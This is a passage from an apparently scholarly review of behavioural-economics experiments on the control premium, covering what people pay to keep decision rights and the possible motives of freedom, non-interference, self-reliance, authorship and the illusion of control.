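Supporters of the fine cooperated much more when the vote had decided the matter, while its opponents at first behaved the same either way. Without the fine, about 24 per cent of its supporters cooperated, regardless of who had made the decision.

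Students also learn from a successful vote that others in their group support the fine. To test whether this information explained the result, Dal Bó and colleagues ran further sessions with 148 students, some of whom learned that at least two members of their group had voted for the fine before the computer imposed it. Of the supporters who knew this, 62.5 per cent cooperated, still well below 82 per cent. The information therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the original gap, although the sessions compared were almost three years apart.

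This experiment measured cooperation, and the students may have cooperated without valuing the vote for its own sake. Under the fine, cooperating earns a student 2 points more than defecting if her partner cooperates, but 30 points less if her partner defects. She should therefore cooperate only if she is about 94 per cent sure that her partner will. A vote might give students that confidence by making cooperation seem the obvious choice.

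A later experiment removed this reason to think about other people. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, had 216 students at the University of York add up sets of two-digit numbers for 20 minutes. They earned either a flat 8 pounds or 25 pence per correct answer, so their pay didn't depend on how well anyone else did. Some groups of three chose between the two schemes by majority vote, and for other groups the computer chose.

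Students whose groups had voted for payment per answer got 47.8 sums right on average, compared with 41.0 when the computer had chosen that scheme. Part of this difference was again due to selection, because the scheme's supporters did better under it than its opponents and were over-represented in groups that chose it. The researchers hadn't asked students in the other groups how they would have voted, so they weighted supporters and opponents by their shares among all voters. This reduced the average to 44.6, and the remaining difference of 3.5 correct answers was not statistically significant. When they applied the same method to the data from Brown, they still found that voting raised cooperation by 13 percentage points.

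The contrast suggests that the vote at Brown worked mainly by changing what students expected of each other. But the York estimate is too imprecise to settle this, since it is compatible with no benefit or with a benefit of as many as nine correct answers.

Evidence from other cooperation experiments is mixed. *A simple twist of fate* (Fatas, Restrepo-Plaza and Banuri, 2024) found that people contributed similar amounts to a public good under democratic and non-democratic arrangements. A review chapter, *A Dividend of Democracy* (2025), concludes that many studies find a benefit from voting, but too many find none for economists to consider it established. Voting for a policy seems to make it more legitimate in some cultures but not in others. This counts against a theory based on innate needs, unless people in different cultures satisfy the same need for autonomy in different ways.

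## Measuring what people pay to decide for themselves

Since the early 2010s, economists have measured how much money people will give up to keep a decision right, the authority to make a particular choice. They call the expected payoff a person gives up this way the "control premium". People may pay it, as our tenants would pay their 25 euros, because they like deciding or because they expect to decide better. The experiments below differ mainly in how they rule out the expectation of deciding better.

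### Betting on one's own answers

One way to allow for people's confidence in themselves is to ask them about it first. In *The Control Premium* (2012; final version 2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler recruited mostly students at the University of Delaware and gave each of them a ten-question quiz and an anonymous partner with a different quiz. Before answering, each participant looked at each of the twenty questions for 15 seconds. She estimated her chance of answering each of her own questions correctly, and her partner's chance of answering each of his correctly.

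She then made ten choices, each between two bets. One paid 20 dollars if she got a particular question right, and the other paid 20 dollars if her partner got one of his right. The screen showed the two probabilities she had given earlier but not the questions, so she couldn't easily revise those estimates.

Both bets pay 20 dollars or nothing, so even a cautious person should take the one she thinks is more likely to pay. Suppose she gives herself a 60 per cent chance of winning and her partner 65 per cent. If she bets on herself, she gives up an expected 5 per cent of 20 dollars, or 1 dollar, by her own estimates. Her estimate of 60 per cent may be wrong, but that mistake can't explain why she turns down a bet she thinks has a 65 per cent chance.

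According to the reference entry *Control premium*, participants in the final version bet on themselves in 65 per cent of decisions, though their own estimates justified it in only 56 per cent. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of her expected earnings. Participants varied a lot. In the 2012 version, the most common premium was zero, more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some preferred to depend on their partner.

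The participants had a reason to report their estimates honestly. If the computer picked an estimate for payment, it drew a random probability. If the participant's estimate was higher than that probability, she won 20 dollars if the question was answered correctly. If her estimate was lower, she got a lottery that paid 20 dollars with the probability drawn. But someone who would rather depend on herself than on a lottery has a reason to overstate her own chances. Her later bets on herself then look justified, so Owens and colleagues underestimate her premium.

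Ambiguity could have the opposite effect. A participant knows more about her own abilities than about a stranger's, so she may trust a 60 per cent estimate for herself more than a 65 per cent estimate for her partner, and prefer to rely on herself. Owens and colleagues tested this by telling some participants how confident the partner was about each question. Others also learned the partner's score on an earlier quiz and how many previous participants had answered the question correctly. The premium showed little sign of falling as the information improved, although even the best-informed participants still had to guess the partner's chances. The design also doesn't rule out regret as an explanation, since someone may expect to feel worse about losing 20 dollars through a stranger's mistake than through her own.

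### Keeping the choice from a better adviser

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) made sure participants did not have to guess how well the delegate would choose. Their 50 participants picked between two coloured shapes. In half the trials the right shape won 10 pounds, and in the other half the wrong shape lost 10 pounds. The participants practised for 120 trials, looking for a rule that did not exist, and each was right half the time.

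In another 120 trials, participants could hand the pick to an adviser whose success rate and fee appeared on the screen. A participant could expect 5 pounds from her own pick in a gain trial, so she should have delegated whenever the adviser's expected payoff, after the fee, was higher. The adviser was the better choice in half of the trials, but participants delegated in only 29 per cent. They kept the decision almost half the time when they should have delegated, and delegated in only about 5 per cent of the cases where the adviser was the worse choice.

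The average participant was indifferent between choosing for herself and delegating only when the adviser offered 8.15 pounds, so she paid a premium of 3.15 pounds to choose for herself. Some of this premium came from overconfidence. At the end, participants guessed they had been right 57 per cent of the time. After correcting for this, the premium was 2.50 pounds in gain trials and 3.53 pounds in loss trials.

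Participants delegated equally often in gain and loss trials, although Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had thought that people might delegate decisions about losses to avoid blaming themselves. This is only a weak test of regret, because participants never learned how any single pick had turned out.

The correction for overconfidence may also be too small. A participant who thinks she is right 57 per cent of the time may feel almost certain about some pairs of shapes and keep the decision for those, which one question at the end can't detect. Participants also estimated accurately how often they had delegated sensibly, and the researchers infer that they knowingly paid for control. But a person can know that she got a quarter of her decisions wrong without knowing which ones.

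Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that ambiguity may have contributed. But people usually dislike unknown odds, which should have favoured the adviser, because participants could see the adviser's success rate on the screen and had to guess their own. Participants also knew that the advisers were computer algorithms, and some may have been reluctant to rely on them.

### Pricing the same lotteries twice

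Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the premium without asking people how confident they were. They first observed the worst result a person would accept from delegating. Later, when there was nothing to delegate, they asked how much that result and the result of keeping control were worth to her.

One participant, the principal, starts with the decision right, and another, the agent, may take it over. Whoever ends up with it picks one of two projects and an effort level e between 0 and 100, which is also the percentage chance that the project succeeds. The decider pays for the effort. In the first of ten games it costs 0.01e² points. A failed project gives each of them 100 points before this cost. If the principal's favourite project succeeds, she gets 220 and the agent 190, and if the agent's favourite succeeds, the amounts are reversed.

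Consider a principal who is neutral about risk and wants only points. If she keeps control, she picks her own project and expects

100 + 1.2e − 0.01e²

If the principal decides, her expected payoff is highest at an effort of 60, where it equals 100 + 72 − 36 = 136. If the agent decides, he picks his own project and pays for the effort, so she expects 100 + 0.9e, where e is his effort, which is also 136 at an effort of 40.

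The principal states the minimum effort she requires from the agent. He gets to make the decision only if the effort he has chosen is at least that high. If she cares only about points, she should require exactly 40. If she required 30, she could lose the decision to an agent who chose 35, and get 131.5 points on average instead of the 136 she would get by keeping control. If she required 50, she would keep control even when the agent had chosen 45, and get 136 points instead of 140.5. She doesn't need to predict what the agent will do, because raising her requirement from 40 to 41 matters only if he has chosen exactly 40.

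If she still requires 50, delegating is worth 145 points to her when the agent does the minimum, and she treats this as no better than the 136 points she gets by keeping control. Her premium is 9 points, or 6.6 per cent of 136.

This calculation works only for someone who is neutral about risk and doesn't care what the agent earns. To avoid assuming either, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's decisions into two lotteries. For a principal who chose an effort of 60 and required 50, they are:

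| | Control lottery | Delegation lottery |
|---|---|---|
| She receives | 184 points with a 60% chance, otherwise 64 | 190 points with a 50% chance, otherwise 100 |
| Another participant receives | 190 points with a 60% chance, otherwise 100 | 195 points with a 50% chance, otherwise 75 |
| Her average | 136 points | 145 points |

In the second part of the experiment, principals saw these lotteries in random order, with no projects and nobody to delegate to. For each lottery, they stated their certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of playing it. The computer then drew a random amount. If it was at least as high as the stated payment, the principal received it, and if not, she played the lottery, so she did best by stating her true minimum.

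If the principal had required an effort of 50 because of her attitude to risk, or out of concern for the agent's earnings, the same attitudes should lead her to value the two lotteries equally. If she values the delegation lottery more, she must have given up something to keep control. With CE for the certainty equivalent, her premium is

(CE of delegation lottery − CE of control lottery) ÷ CE of control lottery

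The delegation lottery is based on the assumption that the agent picks his own favourite project. If a principal thought he might pick hers, she expected more from delegating than the lottery offers, so the formula understates what she gave up by not delegating.

The principals' premium averaged 16.7 per cent. They gave up more points when the stakes were higher, but fewer when their interests conflicted with the agent's. Korting (2019), in *Taking a Load Off*, reports that the premium was between 18 and 26 per cent in the two games where both projects paid the same and there was no conflict. She suggests that fairness explains the difference. When interests conflict, a principal who keeps control forces her favourite project on the agent and may not want to be responsible for that.

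Fairness can also raise the premium. A principal might think that an agent who takes over should work as hard as she would have, and so require an effort of 60. Delegating would then be worth 154 points, and the method would give her a premium of 18 points even if she had no wish to decide anything. Also, the holder of the decision right in these games picks a project, sets the effort and affects what somebody else earns, and principals could value any of these.

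Later studies have at least reproduced the result. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, an earlier version of a replication published in 2023, used the original instructions and software in Cologne. Their 60 principals had an average premium of 17.0 per cent, almost exactly the original figure. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), which investigates the motives behind the premium, also reports a positive premium in France and Japan.

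Buffat and colleagues also had 30 pairs of people act as principal together, expecting pairs to care less about control than individuals. The pairs' average premium was 17.6 per cent, no lower than that of individuals. It was 8.6 per cent among the 21 pairs that had worked together harmoniously and 38.7 per cent among the nine in which someone had felt excluded or had given up. This suggests that quarrelling pairs are more reluctant to give up decisions, but nine pairs are too few to rely on, and a pair that can't agree may simply give inconsistent answers in the two parts of the experiment.

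### How the premium grows

The premium people pay for the pleasure of deciding could be fixed, or rise with what is at stake. Korting tested this with a task modelled on contracts that let an electricity company switch off a customer's air conditioning when demand is high. Her 180 participants, all Cornell students, searched grids of letters for hidden words, earning a dollar for each one they found. On average, they found 3.6 words in 30 seconds and 7.3 in 60, and would pay $2.66 for the extra 30 seconds.

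Korting then offered them a gamble. With an 80 per cent chance, they could buy the extra time for 1.25 dollars, and with a 20 per cent chance, they couldn't buy it at all. They stated the highest fixed price for the extra time that they would rather face than this gamble. For someone who is neutral about risk and values the extra time at 2.66 dollars, it should be

0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 2.66 = 1.53 dollars

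Anything above this is a premium for not losing the option. It averaged 29 cents, or 17 per cent, after Korting corrected for people's tendency to give too much weight to small probabilities. It rose to 53 cents when she doubled the chance of losing the option, and to 59 cents when she doubled the stakes. People therefore behaved as if they were adding a percentage to the value of the decision, though her estimates of that percentage range from 9 to 32 per cent. On average, 76 per cent of participants had a positive premium.

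These participants lost an option, but nobody else chose for them, so the premium is closer to menu value than to chooser value. Korting also asked them to compare the gamble with another that included a 20 per cent chance of being offered the extra time at slightly more than they were willing to pay. They would have no reason to buy it at that price, so the two gambles should be equally good. Yet 70 per cent preferred the gamble with the offer, and many said they liked having the option. People may overestimate what an option will be worth to them. If so, part of the premium comes from misjudging results, which would also explain why it grows with the stakes.

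Korting excluded 137 other participants under rules she had set in advance, mostly because they seemed careless or confused. Excluding them makes the estimates more precise, but people who struggle with gambles may also differ in how much they want control.

### Choosing between equally good options

None of these experiments tested whether people would still pay to choose between two options they like equally, as we asked earlier about the tenant and her two flats. The hard part is finding two such options for each person. Freundt, Herz and Kopp construct a pair for each participant in *Choosing (not) to choose*, published in June 2026.

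Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries. Lottery A was the same every time, with a 75 per cent chance of 1,600 points and a 25 per cent chance of 600, an average of 1,350. Lottery B gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which the researchers varied from 1,890 to 2,840 points. Someone who cares only about the average is indifferent when the prize is 2,100, because B then also averages 1,350. A more cautious person needs a larger prize to find B as attractive as A.

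After each answer, a computer program chose the next prize to reveal as much as possible about the person's point of indifference and how consistently she was answering. For a perfectly consistent participant, ten choices were enough to find that value to within 10 points, or less than a penny.

The participant then saw lottery A next to the version of B that she should like equally well. In ten further choices, she decided whether to pick a lottery herself at a stated price or let an anonymous participant pick for her. The price ranged from 600 points to minus 600, and a negative price meant she received a bonus for picking. The other participant earned a fixed amount whatever happened. Someone who values only results should take any bonus and refuse to pay anything.

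Freundt and colleagues recruited people online for the main experiment and then repeated it with students in a laboratory in Fribourg, where each point was worth more. In a third version, also online, participants could leave the choice to a coin toss instead of a person.

| | Online, a person would pick | Laboratory, a person would pick | Online, a coin would pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,422 | 123 | 195 |
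| Average payment to choose | 67 points | 43 points | 33 points |
| As a share of lottery A's average | 5.0% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Would pay not to choose | 27.1% | 22.8% | 31.3% |

The average of 5 per cent in the main experiment combines two groups with opposite preferences. The people who wanted to choose would pay 14 per cent of the lottery's average value to do so, and those who wanted somebody else to choose would pay 9 per cent to avoid choosing. The average could therefore be close to zero even if both groups had strong preferences. Economists call the second group's preference choice aversion, which means wanting someone or something else to choose even at a cost.

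These figures measure the intrinsic value of choosing only if people were indifferent between the two lotteries. Freundt and colleagues had already excluded 370 people whose answers didn't reveal a point of indifference. Of the 743 who kept the choice and then had to make it, 49.3 per cent picked A and 50.7 per cent picked B, and a bigger prize in B didn't make them more likely to pick it. About half of all participants answered the first ten questions with the highest level of consistency. The researchers estimate that these people could have gained less than 1 per cent by choosing for themselves, yet they would pay 5.6 per cent on average.

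The median payment was only 12 points, or 0.9 per cent of lottery A's average payout. Participants might gain about that much from choosing if they were not exactly indifferent between the options. The average payment is much higher because a minority would pay a lot. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that some people will pay to choose between equally good options, but not that most people would pay a noticeable amount.

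Men would pay more than women on average, and people who said they were willing to take risks would pay more than those who said they weren't. The payments had no clear relationship with scores on five psychological questionnaires that measure how much control people feel they have, or want.

### A coin instead of a person

The average payment halved when the alternative was a coin toss. Among the 97 most consistent people in this version, it was only 15 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Who or what would choose instead seems to matter a good deal. However, Freundt and colleagues ran the coin version in August 2023, 19 months after the last of the main online sessions, and excluded Americans. They didn't randomly assign participants to the two versions, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. Participants also knew the coin's odds but could only guess how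 another person would choose.

It is also unclear whether leaving a choice to a coin means giving it up. Someone could regard the toss as a third lottery, which gives her A half the time and B the other half. By choosing that lottery, she would still be making the whole decision herself.

The main caveat Freundt and colleagues give is that people may care about randomness itself, like the mother who would rather toss a coin than give either child the treat outright. In an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, 29 per cent of participants would pay to have a random device choose between lotteries for them, similar to the 27 per cent who would pay to delegate in the study by Freundt and colleagues.

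A participant who pays to delegate may therefore only want the choice randomized, and one who pays to keep the choice may only want to avoid an extra layer of chance. Freundt and colleagues concede that their experiment can't separate these motives from a preference for or against choosing. But participants were less keen to avoid the coin than to avoid the person. If they had only disliked randomness, they should have been at least as keen to avoid the coin, which suggests that many of them minded somebody else deciding.

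A participant's payment measures only how much more she values choosing than delegating. Someone who enjoys picking a lottery may therefore pay the same amount as someone who hates having it picked for her. The payment also measures this difference only for people who have been asked to choose between the two. A tenant might pay 15 euros to stop the assistant from picking her flat, but she might have been happiest if the flat had come with a new job and she had never had to decide who would pick it.

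### Why the estimates differ

| Experiment | What happens if the person gives up the decision | Average premium |
|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | Her money depends on a partner's quiz answer | 8–15% of expected earnings |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, gain trials | An algorithm picks a shape | 2.50 pounds, when her own pick was worth 5 |
| Bartling and colleagues | Another participant picks a project and an effort level | 16.7% of the value of keeping control |
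| Korting | An option disappears and nobody chooses | 17% of the predicted price |
| Freundt and colleagues | Another participant picks one of two equally good lotteries | 5% of expected value |

Freundt and colleagues attribute their low figure to having removed more of the other reasons to keep a decision. Their participants didn't have to judge anyone's ability, and the choice took no skill and didn't affect anyone else's earnings. A participant who bets on her own quiz answer may enjoy backing herself, and a principal may like having power over an agent, but picking one of two equally good lotteries gives people little to be proud of.

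People may also be more careful with money when they can see how much they are spending. Participants in Freundt and colleagues' experiment saw a price every time they decided whether to choose. The principals in Bartling and colleagues' experiment never saw one, because they set a minimum effort and the researchers worked out afterwards what it had cost them. Owens and colleagues found some support for the idea that seeing the price matters in an additional test, in which 22 participants chose between bets without estimating or seeing any probabilities. These participants bet on themselves more often than the others did, but without their estimates, we can't tell how much of the increase was overconfidence.

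All of these experiments involved small amounts of money. Freundt and colleagues' average of 67 points was worth less than 7 pence online. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues paid each participant the average result of ten trials drawn at random from 120, so someone who gave up 2.50 pounds in one trial lost about 2 pence in expectation. With so little to lose, people can act on a slight preference for deciding, or not bother to work out whether they should delegate. The larger sums in Fribourg didn't produce a significantly different premium, but even there the average payment was only about 22 Swiss centimes.

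The value of choosing may also depend on what is being chosen. The garden-party guest, for example, minded choosing only when it came to the best chair. Freundt and colleagues used lotteries because they could adjust the prizes in small steps, and they warn that preferences may differ in other settings. Few people care which of two equally good lotteries they play, but a tenant may care a great deal about having found her own home. Nobody has yet run the experiment with flats, where five per cent of a 900-euro rent would be 45 euros a month.

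## Authorship, non-interference, power and self-reliance as motives

A tenant might pay 45 euros a month to pick her own flat for several reasons. She might want to be the one who found her home, or she might hate living somewhere that suits another person's taste. If she shares with a friend, she might enjoy deciding where the friend lives. Any of these motives could lead to the same payment, so we couldn't identify hers from the amount alone. But what she would pay if the delegate were someone or something else would depend on her motive.

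### Defining the motives

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, define three of the candidate motives by whose preferences determine whose results. A person has freedom to the extent that her own preferences determine what she gets, and power to the extent that they determine what someone else gets. She experiences interference to the extent that someone else's preferences determine what she gets.

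They measure all three with a formula from information theory. Leaving out a weight for how much the results differ, freedom is

the sum over all results o and tastes t of P(o and t) × log₂ [P(o given t) ÷ P(o)]

Suppose the tenant is equally likely to end up wanting Park Road or Station Road. If she always gets the one she wants, each flat has a probability of 1 when she wants it and ½ overall, so her freedom is log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1. If a coin decides, her taste doesn't change the probabilities, so her freedom is log₂ 1 = 0. The same formula measures interference if the other person's tastes replace hers.

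On this definition, the tenant can be free without picking anything. If the assistant always rents whichever flat she would have wanted, her freedom is still 1 and there is no interference. If she would still pay to pick for herself, she must want something other than freedom in this sense or non-interference.

One possible motive is self-reliance, which *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* defines as the desire to implement one's own decision. Another is authorship, or being the person whose choice or solution produced the result. The two are similar, but someone can want authorship of a result that is certain whatever she decides.

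A delegate with no will of its own, such as a coin or a simple computer program, helps to tell these motives apart:

| Motive | What the person wants | What she does if the delegate has no will of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Her own preferences determine her result | Still pays, if the delegate ignores her preferences |
| Power | Her preferences determine someone else's result | Pays only if her choice affects someone else |
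| Non-interference | Nobody else's preferences determine her result | Pays nothing |
| Self-reliance | Her own decision takes effect | Still pays |
| Authorship | Her own choice or solution produced the result | Still pays, even for an identical result |

Neri and Rommeswinkel find some support for their definition of interference in a trust experiment by Butler and Miller. Participants demanded more compensation for depending on a person who acted deliberately than on a random device. But when the person cared about the result and couldn't foresee it, participants demanded less than for the random device, a difference the definition doesn't explain.

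### Paying to avoid another person's choice

In Neri and Rommeswinkel's experiment, 122 students in Cologne bid for the right to choose between two cards. In a typical round, one card was worth 75 points to the bidder and the other 25, but she didn't learn which was which until after the auction. If she won, she took the better card. If she lost, another student picked a card from a second box, seeing only what the cards were worth to him. His pick was effectively random for her and worth 50 points on average, so a risk-neutral bidder should have bid 25 points.

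A more cautious person should have bid more. To allow for this, Neri and Rommeswinkel later asked the bidders to choose between sure amounts and even chances of a high or low payoff. By their estimate, people bid about 11 points more per round than their caution could justify, or roughly 20 per cent of the difference between the good card and the bad one.

To test whether power was a motive, Neri and Rommeswinkel varied whether the bidder's choice of card affected the other student's payoff. In half the rounds it did, and in the other half he received 70 points whichever card she took. Bids were no higher when she had this power. However, she never learned which card he preferred, so she couldn't tell whether she was helping or hurting him. Neri and Rommeswinkel accept that this may have made power less satisfying.

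One version of the experiment tested whether people were paying for freedom or to avoid interference. The winner got a single card that was certain to be good. She had nothing to choose and couldn't affect the other student, but his choice couldn't affect her. If people had been paying for freedom, they should have overbid less in this version.

Neri and Rommeswinkel compared overbidding with two cards and with one among the 64 bidders whose behaviour best fitted a dislike of interference. When the cards were worth 75 and 25 points, these people overbid by about 19 points with two cards and by only 0.3 points less with one. The estimate of this difference is imprecise, and freedom could account for as much as 9 of the 19 points.

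Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people value decision rights because they dislike interference, a motive that best describes between 56 and 77 per cent of bidders. The 56 per cent figure comes from the two-card versions, where a taste for freedom predicts exactly the same bids. The 77 per cent figure comes from the one-card version, which had only 22 usable bidders.

A bigger difficulty is that losing the auction always meant interference, because no version let a coin decide instead of the other student. Neri and Rommeswinkel therefore had to measure the dislike of interference as the gap between people's bids and their answers to the lottery questions. They concede that other differences between the two tasks may also have affected this gap. For example, the lottery questions stated the odds, while a bidder had to work out that the other student's pick gave her an even chance.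 Some people may also have bid too much because they didn't understand the auction.

### Replacing the person with a program

In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux replaced the human agent with a computer program in two of three versions of an experiment. They used the delegation game of Bartling and colleagues, in which a principal sets the minimum effort she requires before an agent may take over. In one version, the agent was another participant. In another, the program chose on behalf of a participant who had no say but whose earnings were at stake. In the third, the program chose and nobody but the principal was affected.

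The program always picked the project that was best for the agent's side and chose its effort at random. Principals knew this. The table shows how many points more they valued the lottery they had treated as equivalent to delegating than the one they got by keeping control:

| Who would take over | Motives that could matter | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | Non-interference, power, self-reliance | 41 | 19 |
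| A program acting for another participant | Power, self-reliance | 42 | 31 |
| A program, with nobody else affected | Self-reliance | 37 | 41 |

If people disliked interference, the premium should have been higher when a person would take over than when a program would act for that person. It was about the same in France and 12 points lower in Japan. If people valued power, the premium should have been higher when the program acted for somebody than when nobody else was affected. It was 6 points higher in France, which was not statistically significant, and 9 points lower in Japan. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux conclude that self-reliance is the only significant motive in either country.

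The premium probably doesn't come from a dislike of depending on a program that acted at random. The researchers ran further sessions with 172 principals, some of whom faced a program that chose a known level of effort 95 per cent of the time. Making the program more predictable didn't consistently lower the premium.

### Why the two studies disagree

Neri and Rommeswinkel attributed the results of their Cologne experiment to a dislike of interference, while Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux attributed theirs, from France and Japan, to self-reliance. In each case, this was the one motive that no version of the experiment removed. Bidders who lost Neri and Rommeswinkel's auction were always exposed to another person's choice, and principals who delegated in Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux's experiment always lost the chance to carry out their own decision. Both teams measured the motive as whatever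 was left after comparing a game with a set of lotteries, so any error in that comparison would look like evidence of the motive.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux estimated how large such an error might be. If people misjudged probabilities to the usual extent, they would appear to have a premium of about 6 points in Japan and 9.5 in France even if they didn't care who decided. People who were neutral about risk in the game but cautious about the lotteries could produce the whole premium, but only if they were far more cautious than most participants in other experiments. Such an error probably explains some of the premium, but not all of it.

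The definitions also explain part of the conflict. A bidder who wins a single card has no decision to implement, so self-reliance can't explain why she overbids. A program has no preferences, so a dislike of interference can't explain why a principal pays to avoid giving it control. If both results are sound, people must have at least two motives, and the circumstances determine which one affects their behavior.

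The timing of the decision may be what matters. A bidder in Cologne hadn't yet seen what her cards were worth, so she had no decision of her own for the other student to override. The principals chose a project and an effort level at the same time as they set their terms for delegating, so they knew which plan they would give up. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux suggest that the desire to implement a decision already taken may crowd out the concern for independence. To test this, researchers would have to vary whether people decide before or after learning that someone else might choose.

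Both studies found that power adds little. But Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, reports that Pikulina and Tergiman found people willing to pay for a right whose only effect was to let them set another person's payoff. Some people evidently value power when they can see what they are doing with it.

### Leaving losses to chance

Meemann's own experiment avoids some of these problems. She first found pairs of lotteries that each of her 107 participants in Hamburg liked equally, then asked how much they would pay, up to 20 points (1 euro), for the right to choose between them. Without that right, either the computer chose at random or another participant chose for them, in some cases knowing how cautious they were. She included the informed participant to see whether people particularly dislike a delegate who might claim to know what is good for them.

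Half the lotteries involved gains. In the other half, people received 250 points and stood to lose some of them, but the final amounts were the same as in the lotteries with gains. The table shows the average payment among the 95 people who offered something at least once:

| Who would choose | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Another participant | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |
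| Another participant who knew how cautious they were | 6.9 points | 7.5 points |

With gains, people paid about as much to avoid chance as to avoid a person, which agrees with the results from France and Japan. They paid more to avoid a person only with losses. Meemann concludes that people mainly want to determine their own results, and that a dislike of interference also matters when they face losses. The additional effect of an informed delegate wasn't statistically significant.

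Describing the results as losses lowered what people paid to avoid chance but barely changed what they paid to avoid an uninformed participant. This also allows the opposite interpretation, that people were glad to leave an unpleasant choice to chance, which nobody, including themselves, could blame.

These comparisons are more reliable than the payments themselves. Participants couldn't offer negative amounts, so Meemann recorded those who would have paid to avoid choosing as paying nothing, and careless answers could only raise the average. She also had usable data from only about two sessions for each kind of delegate. Still, her results with losses, but not those with gains, fit Freundt and colleagues' finding that people paid less to avoid a coin than to avoid a person.

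### Paying for one's own solution

In all these experiments, giving up the decision could change the result. Lübbecke and Schnedler removed that possibility in *Don't Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship* (2019). They gave 302 students at the University of Paderborn a logical puzzle that looked harder than it was, and 225 solved it. Each student was paired with an observer, who also earned a bonus if the correct solution was submitted. The observer could pay to replace the student's solution with the correct one, without knowing whether the student's was already correct.

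The student then learned whether she had solved the puzzle. Before she knew what the observer had done, she decided whether to reject his help if he offered it. Rejecting it cost 10 cents and meant that her own solution would count instead of the one supplied.

For students who had solved the puzzle, the two solutions were identical and earned the same bonus. Rejecting help didn't affect the observer's pay, so they couldn't punish him for doubting them by rejecting it. Even so, 49 of the 225, or 22 per cent, chose to pay.

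Some of the students who rejected help might have misread the screen. To estimate how often people pay for nothing by mistake, Lübbecke and Schnedler later offered most participants a choice between two lists of coins for receiving their earnings. The lists contained the same coins in a different order, but one cost 10 cents. Of the 172 successful students who saw the lists, six chose the one that cost money, an error rate of 3.5 per cent. In the same group, 20.9 per cent had rejected help.

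A student might reject help to show the observer that she could solve the puzzle, or to show him that she had earned the bonus herself. She might also want to have earned it herself whether or not anyone knew. Lübbecke and Schnedler separated these motives by varying what the observer would learn:

| What the observer learned | Motives that could matter | Successful students who rejected help |
|---|---|---|
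| Only whether she rejected help | Showing ability, showing authorship, wanting authorship | 24% (19 of 78) |
| Whether she rejected help and whether she was right | Showing authorship, wanting authorship | 26% (20 of 76) |
| Only whether she was right | Wanting authorship | 14% (10 of 71) |

About as many students paid when the observer would learn anyway that they were right, which suggests that they weren't trying to prove their ability. The share who paid fell from 26 to 14 per cent when he wouldn't learn that they had rejected his help, which suggests that some of them wanted him to know. The evidence for this drop is weak, since chance alone would produce a difference this large in either direction about one time in ten. Lübbecke and Schnedler attribute the remaining 14 per cent, which is well above the error rate, to a genuine preference for authorship.

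In 2019 students also responded to ten prices, from 10 cents to 10.80 euros. Those who rejected help would pay 2.10 euros on average, about a quarter of their 8-euro bonus. Most students wouldn't pay anything, so the average over everyone who solved the puzzle was probably below 50 cents.

The error rate may be too low a benchmark, however. Of the 77 students who got the puzzle wrong, ten (13 per cent) also insisted on their own solution, although they had been told it was wrong and would lose the bonus if it counted. Almost the same share of successful students rejected help when unobserved. The ten unsuccessful students may have preferred an honest failure to a success they hadn't earned, which would be a remarkably strong preference for authorship. But if they had misunderstood the question, a similar share of the successful students may have misunderstood it too.

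The wording could also have influenced the students. They were asked whether they wanted to "resist" an "interference", while the question about coins contained nothing to resist. Lübbecke and Schnedler think this language was more likely to discourage people from resisting, but it may have suggested to others that accepting help was a sign of weakness.

The students who paid may not have wanted authorship. A student might have objected to another person replacing her solution even if she didn't care whose solution earned the bonus. Using a program instead of a human observer would have helped to separate authorship from non-interference. Lübbecke and Schnedler kept a human observer because they wanted to know whether students were sending him a message, and they couldn't have tested that with a program.

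### Illusion of control

People may also pay to choose because they think choosing will bring them luck. In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer called this the illusion of control and defined it as expecting a greater chance of personal success than the objective odds justify. In one of her experiments, office workers who had picked their own one-dollar lottery ticket wanted almost nine dollars to sell it, while those whose ticket was chosen for them wanted about two.

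Lübbecke and Schnedler describe an experiment by Sloof and von Siemens in which people paid an average of 80 cents to decide which of two identical lotteries to play, instead of leaving the decision to another participant who knew no more than they did. Sloof and von Siemens argue that people thought they could influence the outcome by choosing. Someone with this illusion pays because she expects a better result, so her motive is instrumental even though choosing doesn't improve the result.

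This is a problem for the test with two equally good options. A person can be indifferent between two lotteries and still believe that picking one makes it more likely to win. The illusion matters less when a tenant chooses between two flats she has inspected, since little is left to luck.

Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy measured the illusion of control by asking what people would pay to roll a die themselves. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux adapted their method by offering principals the chance to stop two electronic dice, whose numbers changed too fast for anyone to aim for a particular one. About 65 per cent of principals in France and 72 per cent in Japan would pay nothing for this. Those who would pay more didn't have a significantly higher premium in the delegation game. Meemann asked a hypothetical version of the question and found only a weak connection, and only for gains.

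The illusion therefore doesn't seem to explain most of what these researchers attribute to self-reliance or self-determination, though someone who knows she can't control dice may still trust her luck in picking a project. It explains even less where nothing is left to chance. The winner of Neri and Rommeswinkel's single card was certain to get the good payoff, and Lübbecke and Schnedler's students already knew that their solution was right.

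### Attachment to what one has chosen or made

People may also come to like something more because they chose it. In a 1956 study by Jack Brehm, women rated household products, chose one of two to keep, and rated them all again. On average, they rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists repeated this "free-choice" experiment for decades and took the results as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

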